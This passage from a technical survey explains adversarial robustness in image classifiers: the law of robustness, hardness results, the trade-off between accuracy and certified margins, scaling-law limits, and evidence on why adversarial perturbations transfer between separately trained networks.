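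The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about networks with one hidden layer of m units and no limit on the size of their weights. It states that L is at least about √(n/m), so a smooth fit takes roughly one unit per training example. Bubeck and Sellke's proof doesn't settle the conjecture because it assumes the weights are bounded, and they showed that networks with one more layer can violate the law when the weights are unbounded.

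*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and all other piecewise linear units. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the score along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces can't cancel. A score with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L at a kink, so a limit on L also limits the size of every kink, however large the original weights were. The conjecture is still open without the logarithmic factor and in most cases with smoothly curved units.

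### Data against size

Both the law and the collapse of small networks concern fitting the training set, while the experiments by Schmidt and colleagues and by Prach and Lampert concern new pictures. On CIFAR-10, large networks already fit the training pictures robustly but still fail on test pictures, so lack of data limits them more than network size does. The smallest MNIST networks were too small to fit even the training digits.

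Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once there are many times more pictures. Their fixed-size networks gained less and less as the amount of synthetic data grew, which supports this. The limits on data and network size help explain why the attempt to widen margins has only partly succeeded. They explain little about why standard training produces small margins, because all these networks were trained to be robust.

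### Tasks that are hard to compute

The third explanation Bubeck and colleagues list is that there is enough data but not enough computation. They constructed a task whose inputs look like Gaussian noise except in a few hidden directions, where the two classes are far apart. An additional input value reveals the label, so a linear classifier can easily be accurate, but a small perturbation hides that value, so a robust classifier has to find the hidden directions.

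"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" proves that learning a robust classifier for a particular task is hard in the statistical query model, in which an algorithm can't inspect individual examples and can ask only for averages over the data. Most common training methods work this way, including those that follow the average gradient of the loss. A robust classifier for this task depends on hidden directions in the data, and the averages contain almost no information about them because the data in those directions match many of the statistics of a Gaussian. An algorithm would need exponentially many queries, even if every answer were exponentially precise. The proof relies on no unproven hardness assumption, but it doesn't cover methods that use individual examples, such as nearest-example classifiers.

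A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covers every efficient algorithm but relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption. One class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator based on the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart. Without them, this is infeasible if the assumption holds. The assumption is that squares are hard to recognise in arithmetic modulo that product, and it fails if factoring is easy. Again, an extra value reveals the label until an attacker changes it.

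In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed that the efficient robust classifier in this task tolerates changes to only a fixed number of bits. By adding an error-correcting code, which stores the bits redundantly, they built tasks that have a classifier able to withstand changes to one bit in eight. Learning such a classifier is infeasible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A second construction assumes that it is hard to solve certain systems of equations with small random errors, as in the problems called learning parity with noise and learning with errors.

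In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. This removed the support for two results about linear classifiers. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) used the hypothesis to show that finding a linear classifier with nearly the lowest error achievable at margin γ takes about 2^(1/γ²) time, so halving the margin quadruples the exponent. The paper's algorithm, which takes roughly that long, still works, but a much faster one may now be possible. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) relies on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which the refutation also disproves.

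| Result | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden directions | None, within the statistical query model | Unaffected |
| Generator based on primes | Quadratic residuosity | No public refutation |
| Error-correcting codes | One-way functions exist | No public refutation |
| Equations with errors | Parity with noise, or learning with errors | No public refutation |
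| Linear classifiers with label noise | Exponential Time Hypothesis or its stronger version | Assumption refuted, lower bounds unproved |

The entry for quadratic residuosity is the least secure. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours of a break of RSA, an encryption system that also depends on factoring, were false. Two days later, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Learning with errors belongs to lattice cryptography, on which Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. One describes a new quantum attack on two encryption standards, which poses no immediate threat, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

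The tasks are artificial, even if all the remaining assumptions hold, and Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that classifying photographs resembles them. They proved a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier but no efficient way to learn it would yield a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if image classification produced either, so they suggest that natural tasks may have an efficient learning method that nobody has found yet. However, the converse uses a strict definition of "hard to learn", in which one efficient attack must defeat every efficient learner, so robust image classification could still be hard in a weaker sense.

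## Can a classifier be accurate and keep a wide margin?

If natural images allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, small margins are a result of how classifiers have been trained so far, and more data, larger networks or more computing time might widen them. Otherwise, every accurate classifier will have small margins, however it is trained. The theorems about high-dimensional space don't settle which is true, because they assume data far more spread out than photographs. Tsipras and colleagues proved a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but only for an artificial data distribution.

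### The distance between classes

If two images of different classes are at most 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give that midpoint only one label, so an attacker who can change an image by up to ε can cause an error on at least one of the two. Enough such pairs would make robust classification impossible. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) looked for them in four image datasets.

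Pictures of different classes in common datasets are almost always farther apart than the usual perturbation budget. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two differ by 0.212 in L-infinity, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031 (8/255). No test picture is closer than 0.220 to a training picture of another class. The smallest distance between training pictures of different classes is 0.737 for MNIST, against a budget of 0.1, and 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet, against a budget of 0.005. The few exceptions were very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. In SVHN, removing three of the 73,257 training pictures raised the smallest distance to 0.094.

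Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are separated in this way. Suppose pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An unperturbed picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size t changes each distance by at most t, so the perturbed picture is within t of its own class and at least 2r − t from the others. The answer stays correct as long as t is smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255.

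This classifier needs every picture that could belong to each class, but a real learner has only its training pictures. A new photograph of a dog may be closer to a training picture of a horse than to any training picture of a dog. Prach and Lampert estimate that a nearest-example classifier would need at least 10^31 CIFAR-10 pictures, far more than any real training set contains. The separation between classes was also measured on a finite sample, and adding pictures can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues accept that their result doesn't guarantee robustness on every possible photograph, but argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

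Separation is also a weak property. The L-infinity distance between two pictures is their largest difference at any single colour value, so one pixel can be enough to keep two photographs far apart. If someone shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, photographs with different labels would still be far apart, except for near-duplicates. The theorem would then provide a robust classifier for the shuffled labels, even though nobody could learn anything from them that applies to new pictures. The measurement removes one reason to think robustness is impossible on these benchmarks, which is that the classes overlap, but it provides little evidence about whether a classifier can be robust on pictures it has never seen.

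### What robustness costs in accuracy

A classifier fails under attack either because it gets the ordinary picture wrong or because it gets it right with a margin no larger than the budget. TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, has a separate term for each kind of failure:

loss = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two lists differ and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards the right answer on the original picture. The second doesn't depend on the label and rewards giving the same answer throughout the ball, so a network that gave the same probabilities for every picture would satisfy it perfectly. The weight β sets how much consistency counts relative to correctness.

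Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10, using PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.031:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.69% | 52.32% |

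Most of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes with the first step away from standard training. Increasing β from 1 to 6 raises robust accuracy by about five points and lowers ordinary accuracy by only half a point. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, improves both figures at least slightly.

The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training pictures correctly under attack, but less than half that share of its test pictures. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from training methods that generalise badly, not from the task itself. Their MNIST results fit this conclusion. With β = 6 and a budget of 0.1, the larger of their two networks classified 99.59% of ordinary digits correctly and 98.73% under attack, compared with 99.51% and 86.01% after standard training. This network gained robustness without losing accuracy,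 though the attack used only ten steps of PGD, which is a weak test. The smaller network lost accuracy as β rose, and at β = 6 it lost robustness as well.

For photographs the cost persists. *VanillaBench* compares the networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with standard networks. Where it found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by these averages:

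| Data and budget | Networks compared | Average loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in L2 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L-infinity | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 in L-infinity | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 in L-infinity | 10 | 14.0 points |

About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks in the L-infinity rankings also trained on extra images. Those images would have helped a standard network too, so the averages may understate how much robust training lowers accuracy.

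The accuracy gap between robust and standard networks narrowed for several years. The robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 had an average accuracy of 62.56%, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%. Over the same period, the best standard accuracy rose from 87.54% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS, a 2024 method that combines a robust classifier with a standard one, came within 4.3 points of the best standard network. But RobustBench had no entry newer than 2024 when *VanillaBench* appeared in July 2026, so it provides no evidence of progress since then.

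### The best results so far

The first three rows below are upper bounds from AutoAttack, as listed on RobustBench. The others are certified lower bounds for the LipNeXt networks from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026). No row gives both bounds.

| Data | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in L-infinity | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |
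| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in L2 | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in L-infinity | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 in L2 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Certificate |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 in L2 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Certificate |
| ImageNet | 0.14 in L2 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Certificate |
| ImageNet | 1 in L2 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Certificate |

LipNeXt is a 1-Lipschitz network, so the difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the input. A gap of 0.2 between the top two scores therefore guarantees that no perturbation smaller than 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, can change the prediction. Earlier networks of this kind needed heavy computation to keep each layer within the limit, and most stayed small. Hu and Fredrikson's team restricted the weight updates so that the main weight matrices always act as rotations or reflections, which preserve distances. They also replaced convolutions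 with shifts of the features, which do the same. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was still rising with size.

The certified distances are very short. An L2 perturbation of 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each colour value by about 0.65/255, and over a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture by less than 0.1/255. A certificate that covered the whole L-infinity ball of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would need an L2 distance of 1.74. Even so, the CIFAR-10 network provably has margins of at least 0.42 around more than half of the test pictures, twice the mean distance Croce and Hein found for their eight-layer network.

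Low certified accuracy doesn't prove that margins are narrow, because a network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). The need for a proof also restricts the network's design. The attention layers in transformers have no upper limit on how fast their output can change, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

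Randomised smoothing gives probabilistic guarantees and avoids this restriction because it works with any network. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues combined it with a pretrained model that removes the noise before classification. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2% at a shorter distance.

Smoothing has its own trade-off, which the noise level σ controls. If σ is 0.25, a class with 99.9% of the votes gets a certified distance of only 0.77. If σ is 1, a class needs just 84% of the votes for a distance of 1, but the noise hides more of the picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) varies the noise level from picture to picture. A second smoothed network chooses the level, and the certificate extends only as far as both the choice and the answer are guaranteed to stay the same. Compared with earlier methods that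 adapt the noise, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 15.6% at a distance of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. Part of the measured trade-off therefore came from using one noise level for every picture.

### Scaling up

To find out whether larger networks and more data would close the gap, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures. They fitted the loss under attack with the formula

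loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is a floor that neither can lower. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones. With good pictures, the fit recommends enlarging the network and the dataset at about the same rate, roughly threefold each for ten times the computation.

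A network of the size the formula recommended scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, almost a point higher than the previous record holder, using the same amount of computation and less than a third of the parameters. The largest network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on ordinary pictures.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates almost nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest training run, and it applies to one family of networks and one training method. It is good evidence that scaling up the 2024 approach won't solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out a better approach.

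Progress since then has been small. Amini and colleagues modified a network of the same architecture after training and reached the 75.28% in the table, 1.6 points above the 2024 figure. That was still the highest result on RobustBench in July 2026.

### When the attack changes what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether the test itself might cause the predicted ceiling. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the 2,629 perturbed pictures that had fooled the best network. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four chose its original label, or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The rest were too ambiguous to classify.

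If people would get all the other test pictures right, their average accuracy on the perturbed test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement may be partly luck, because there were only three raters, all from the research team, and the extrapolation was long. It is more certain that a perturbation of 8/255 is not always small. It destroyed the evidence for the original class in about 7% of test pictures, and a classifier that agreed with people would rightly change its answer on those pictures.

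The invalid pictures explain only part of the shortfall. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, still well below the estimated 96.46% for people. In nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks, people could still classify the altered picture.

The result also limits what we can conclude from the separation that Yang and colleagues measured. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are at least 0.212 from those of other classes, but some are within 0.031 of a picture that people would put in another class. The measurement covered only photographs, so it left out such pictures. A classifier could score 100% on the benchmark by keeping the original label for all 727 invalid pictures, but its labels would then differ from people's on many of them.

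### How robust is human vision?

Several experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues summarise complicate Prach and Lampert's use of human vision as proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found in 2018 that perturbations designed to fool standard networks can also mislead people, but only if they have little time to look. In 2023 Gaziv and colleagues misled people with small L2 perturbations of ImageNet pictures. The perturbations worked better when the attacked network had first been made robust, and giving people more time to look didn't always help them. Guo and colleagues reported in 2022 that neurons in the primate visual system are susceptible too.

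Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so attacks on people have to use perturbations made for networks. Researchers would not consider a network robust if it had been tested only on perturbations made for other networks, and the true margins of human vision may be smaller than they seem. The comparison is also partly circular, because human judgement defines the true class. If a perturbation changes people's answer even after a careful look, researchers say that the class has changed, not that people were wrong. Human vision is still strong evidence that a classifier can withstand the perturbations that fool standard networks, but nobody knows whether human vision withstands every perturbation of 8/255 that leaves the class intact.

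### Margins that are too wide

A classifier can also keep the same answer after the correct one has changed. Suppose that a picture of one class lies at 0 on a line and a picture of another class at 1, and that people switch from the first class to the second at 0.3. The boundary with the widest margins is at 0.5, but a classifier that uses it is wrong about everything between 0.3 and 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced errors of this kind in real networks by making small changes that altered the class people saw but not the network's answer. The attacks worked on adversarially trained networks and even on certified ones. A certificate proves only that the answer stays the same, so in these cases it guaranteed a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues call such classifiers excessively invariant,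 and found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make this problem worse.

A perturbation budget of 0.4 is too large for MNIST. The closest two training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so the picture halfway between them is about 0.37 from each. No classifier can be right everywhere within 0.4 of both digits, because the halfway picture would need two labels. For other digits, a much smaller perturbation may change people's answer, and training with one budget for every picture does not allow for this. The right margin for a picture is its distance to the true boundary. That distance varies between pictures, and nobody has measured it for photographs.

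### What would settle the question

A single classifier could show that high accuracy and a wide margin are compatible. On CIFAR-10, it would have to match the 99.5% accuracy of the best standard networks without having seen the test pictures, and have a certificate for the full budget of 8/255 on almost every test picture. The only exceptions would be pictures that, according to independent raters, can change class within that budget. The same result on ImageNet would be more convincing, because CIFAR-10 pictures are so small. High accuracy under AutoAttack would be encouraging, but a stronger attack might still fool the classifier.

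Showing that no classifier can be both accurate and wide-margined is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible classifier, including those nobody has thought of, so a levelling-off in the scaling curves isn't enough. Many pairs of real photographs from different classes within 2ε of each other could prove it, because no classifier can be robustly correct on both pictures in such a pair. If 10% of pictures fell into separate pairs like this, no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 95%. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that estimated limits of this general type on standard datasets and found that they rule out nothing at the usual budgets. A far larger collection of labelled photographs would show whether the closest pairs keep getting closer. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between pictures from different classes would have to fall from 0.212 to 0.063 before the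 first such pair appeared.

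## Why the same perturbations fool separately trained networks

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can train another network for the same task, run PGD on that one, and reuse the perturbations. If they also fool the first network, researchers say that the perturbations transfer. Transfer also helps test explanations of small margins. Two networks that start from different random weights share few accidents of training. *ironing out the squiggles*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, compares such accidents to the bugs in a hastily written program that happens to pass its tests. A second such program would probably have different bugs. A pattern in the data, or a tendency that all networks share, would recur across networks.

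A perturbation can transfer between two networks even if they are not sensitive in nearly the same directions. If the second network's boundary is flat near a picture, a perturbation at an angle θ to the shortest route across must have a length of margin / cos θ to reach it. Croce and Hein's eight-layer CIFAR-10 network had a mean margin of about 0.21, and a perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 can be up to 1.74 long. At that margin and length, a cosine of 0.12 is enough to reach the boundary. This is about seven times the typical cosine between random directions, but it still corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees. Transfer at this budget therefore shows only that the two networks are sensitive in overlapping directions.

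### How often perturbations transfer

Mądry and colleagues measured transfer between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies of their large network under seven steps of PGD:

| Network attacked | Ordinary pictures | PGD on the network itself | PGD on a separate standard network | PGD on a separate PGD-trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
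| PGD training | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 64.2% |

Perturbations transferred completely between the two standard networks. Those from the other network reduced accuracy more than PGD on the network's own gradients, so the 4.1% accuracy under PGD overstated the network's robust accuracy. When one or both of the standard networks were smaller, accuracy under transferred perturbations was between 1.4% and 10.9%.

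Perturbations from a standard network lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, to 86.0%. Running 20 steps of PGD on the network itself lowered it to 45.8%, so anyone who tested it only with perturbations made on other networks would greatly overestimate its margins. Perturbations from another PGD-trained network lowered its accuracy to 64.2%. PGD-trained networks therefore also share weaknesses, but these are mostly different from the ones standard networks share.

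Mądry and colleagues concluded that larger networks are less susceptible to transfer. For example, when perturbations computed on one PGD-trained copy of a network were tested on another, the large network classified 64.2% of pictures correctly and the smaller one 57.7%. But the smaller network was also less accurate on ordinary pictures, at 79.4%, so the perturbations lowered both networks' accuracy by about the same amount, 23 and 22 points.

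Ilyas and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found that perturbations made for one network also fool networks with different architectures and networks trained on separate samples of pictures. The second finding matters because two networks trained on the same pictures could overfit the same chance patterns in them.

It is harder to make a second network choose a particular wrong class. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) used PGD on a ResNet18 to push CIFAR-10 pictures towards a chosen class. At a budget of 8/255, this succeeded 99.6% of the time on the attacked network and 52.1% on a newly trained one. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the success rate on the new network rose to 82.5%. If the new network had made errors at random, at most about one picture in nine would have ended up in the chosen class. So when a perturbation fools two separately trained networks,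 they tend to make the same mistake.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) reports that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found "universal" perturbations, each of which works on many different pictures, and that these also carry over between networks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the smallest perturbations for different pictures lie largely in a few common directions, and takes both findings as a sign that networks exploit simple, brittle features of the dataset.

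A perturbation that works on many pictures but only one network would be much weaker evidence for this. In Melamed and colleagues' theorem about leftover weights, a single direction works for every picture on the data subspace, but that direction comes from the network's random starting weights, so a second network would have its own, almost perpendicular to the first.

### What the explanations predict

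Neither leftover random weights nor the small margins of untrained networks can therefore explain transfer. The theorems about high-dimensional space don't explain it either, because they show that every classifier of a certain accuracy has errors close to most inputs, but not that two classifiers have errors in the same direction from a given input.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights also lines up with another's. Mądry and colleagues found some support for this on MNIST. The gradients of two standard networks for the same digit were somewhat correlated, while one network's gradients for random pairs of digits were not. But linearity only explains how small effects add up. The networks' weights must be similar for some other reason, and the obvious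 candidate is the data.

The data-surface explanation also doesn't explain why separately trained networks would share perturbations. In Shamir and colleagues' chessboard example, the boundary passed just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. A boundary just above the red clusters and just below the blue ones would classify them equally well, but a perturbation that moved a red point down across the first boundary would move it away from the second. With photographs, thousands of directions are perpendicular to the surface, so two networks are unlikely to be vulnerable along the same one by chance.

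The work on implicit bias explains this better. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, the perturbation that fools the network is the sum of one class's training examples minus the sum of the other's, scaled down. It doesn't depend on the starting weights, so it should fool every network that meets the theorem's conditions. It is also the same for every training example, apart from its sign. The theorem therefore predicts both transfer and universal perturbations, but only for nearly perpendicular data.

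Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same kind of data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools them all. This fits the 86.0% in the table, since adversarial training discourages a network from using such features. To test a further prediction, they trained five architectures on the pictures that they had perturbed with a ResNet-50 and relabelled with the next class in the list. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations after ordinary training. However, five architectures are a small sample, and one that resembles a ResNet-50 for any reason would probably both learn more from the pictures and be fooled more often.

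### Shared feature geometry

Stevinson and colleagues propose that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their overlapping features in the same way. They tested this with their artificial networks, which compress the evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions. They varied which classes' evidence tended to appear together in the data. For each variation, they compared 45 pairs of separately trained networks.

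| Evidence in the data | Arrangement of the features | Attacks that transferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent for every class | Varies from network to network | 5% |
| Appears together for pairs of classes | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Appears together for neighbours in a ring of classes | Nearly the same, apart from rotation | 98% |

Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change the best perturbation, because that perturbation depends only on the dot products between the directions, which rotation preserves. The scores of these linear networks also depend only on those dot products, so two networks that differ by a rotation compute the same scores for every input. Any perturbation that fools one therefore fools the other, so the 98% is hardly surprising.

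The 5% result is more informative because those networks were accurate and had superposition, yet shared few adversarial examples. Superposition can make a network fragile, but in this experiment different networks were fragile in the same way only when the data had correlations.

Stevinson and colleagues also compared vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The overlaps between class directions were similar across networks, with a correlation of 0.99 when the last layer before the scores had two dimensions and 0.80 when it had ten. The directions for similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to be close together. With ten dimensions, however, the overlaps were a poor predictor of how attacks changed the scores, so they probably explain little of the transfer between accurate classifiers.

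### What do the relabelled pictures teach?

The relabelled-data experiment is closely related to transfer, because one network learned to classify ordinary pictures by training on perturbations made for another. The online journal *Distill* published a debate about the experiment in 2019.

In the version with random target classes, part of the result came from traces of the target's visible appearance. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on those pictures using only ten robust features. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the target was always the next class in the list, the accuracy was 6.81%. Goh found no leakage in that version and thought it plausible that non-robust features explain most of its result.

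Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations aren't needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, had it label the training pictures, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled pictures classified 49.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. In another test, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, calling a dress an "8", for example. A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91.04% of MNIST digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the relabelled pictures pass on what the first network has learned, which is known as distillation.

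Ilyas and the rest of the original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this is close to their own view. The experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights, and it could not do well on new pictures if the features it learned were useless. An important difference between the experiments is that Wallace's labels depended on how the first network responded to each picture. If that network called a horse on grass a "frog", the label revealed that it associated green with frogs. Ilyas and colleagues chose their labels at random or from the true class alone, so only the perturbations could carry information about what the first network had learned.

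Nakkiran's objection was that adversarial examples can also be "just bugs", meaning quirks of one network. To show this, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet18s and changed the attack so that it lowers

loss = L(attacked network, target class) + average of L(other networks, true class).

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the version of the relabelling experiment in which the target is always the next class. These are the results at a budget of 8/255:

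| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Correct answers after training on the relabelled pictures | "Next class" answers after that training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new attack fooled its target almost every time, but its perturbations hardly transferred, even to a network that wasn't used to make them. A new network trained on the perturbed images also learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Most networks therefore have some decision boundaries of their own within the usual perturbation budget, as well as shared ones.

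The perturbations may still contain useful features despite this result. The second term strengthens patterns of the true class whenever the other networks' confidence in it starts to fall, and these patterns may cancel or outweigh those of the target class. Training on such pictures would then favour the "next class" answer, as observed.

Even with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's new network gave the "next class" answer more often than the correct one, so it relied more on visible features than on the perturbations. Its 23.7% accuracy was still more than twice what guessing would give. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, which used an L2 budget of 0.5, the new network gave the correct answer more often, so which kind of feature dominates evidently depends on the details of the experiment.

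Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple linear classifier withstands L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. When a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction for almost every test picture. Stopping training after one epoch produced a robust network. The experiment shows that overfitting alone can produce tiny margins. Tanay and Griffin found the same kind of fragility when they replaced some of their training pictures with noise.

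Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, so fixing the bugs would not eliminate them. They also point out that networks trained on the perturbations that did not transfer did not learn useful features, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

Ordinary attacks can find decision boundaries that come from quirks of the individual network as well as ones that come from patterns shared across networks. Crawford and colleagues' measurements at different perturbation budgets suggest that the nearest boundary often comes from a quirk, and that shared patterns create others a little further away.

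### Theories of learning from perturbations

Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelling result differently. They suggest that perturbations contain overlapping combinations of features the network uses, but they have not tested this directly. Other researchers have proved that simple networks can learn from perturbations.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular training examples. After long training, such a network has a flat boundary. The best perturbation is then a weighted sum of all the training examples, with those from one class added and those from the other subtracted, so each perturbation contains some information about the whole training set.

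The theory also covers perturbations added to pure noise. Suppose a learner multiplies each of 50,000 perturbed noise pictures by its label, 1 or −1, and averages the results. If each picture has 3,072 values between −1 and 1, the averaged noise has a length of only about 0.14. Multiplying by the labels makes all the perturbations point in the same direction, so if each has length 0.5, their average does too. The learner therefore recovers the first network's rule without seeing any photographs.

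A second paper by the same researchers, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the assumption about the data but assumes very wide networks. For CIFAR-10, the required width is at least on the order of 3,072², or about nine million hidden units, though about 100 were enough in experiments on Gaussian data. The perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of training examples. Under certain conditions, a network trained only on perturbations makes the same predictions as the original network.

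These theorems support Wallace's point that a new network can copy an old one's rule, whatever that rule is based on. With random labels, a network would learn just as well from a faint copy of a large, robust pattern as from a tiny pattern. Success in that version of the experiment therefore doesn't show that the data contain non-robust features.

Fixed labels are a stricter test because the large patterns then lead the new network to the wrong answer. In the theory for nearly perpendicular data, with two classes of equal size, swapped labels and equal weights for all examples, the new network is right on ordinary inputs only if the perturbation is longer than half the distance between the class averages, and the theorem allows only shorter perturbations. To explain learning from swapped labels, Kumano and colleagues also assume that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. On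 CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned from fixed labels with perturbations of length 0.5, which suggests that photographs contain predictive patterns small enough for such a perturbation to reverse.
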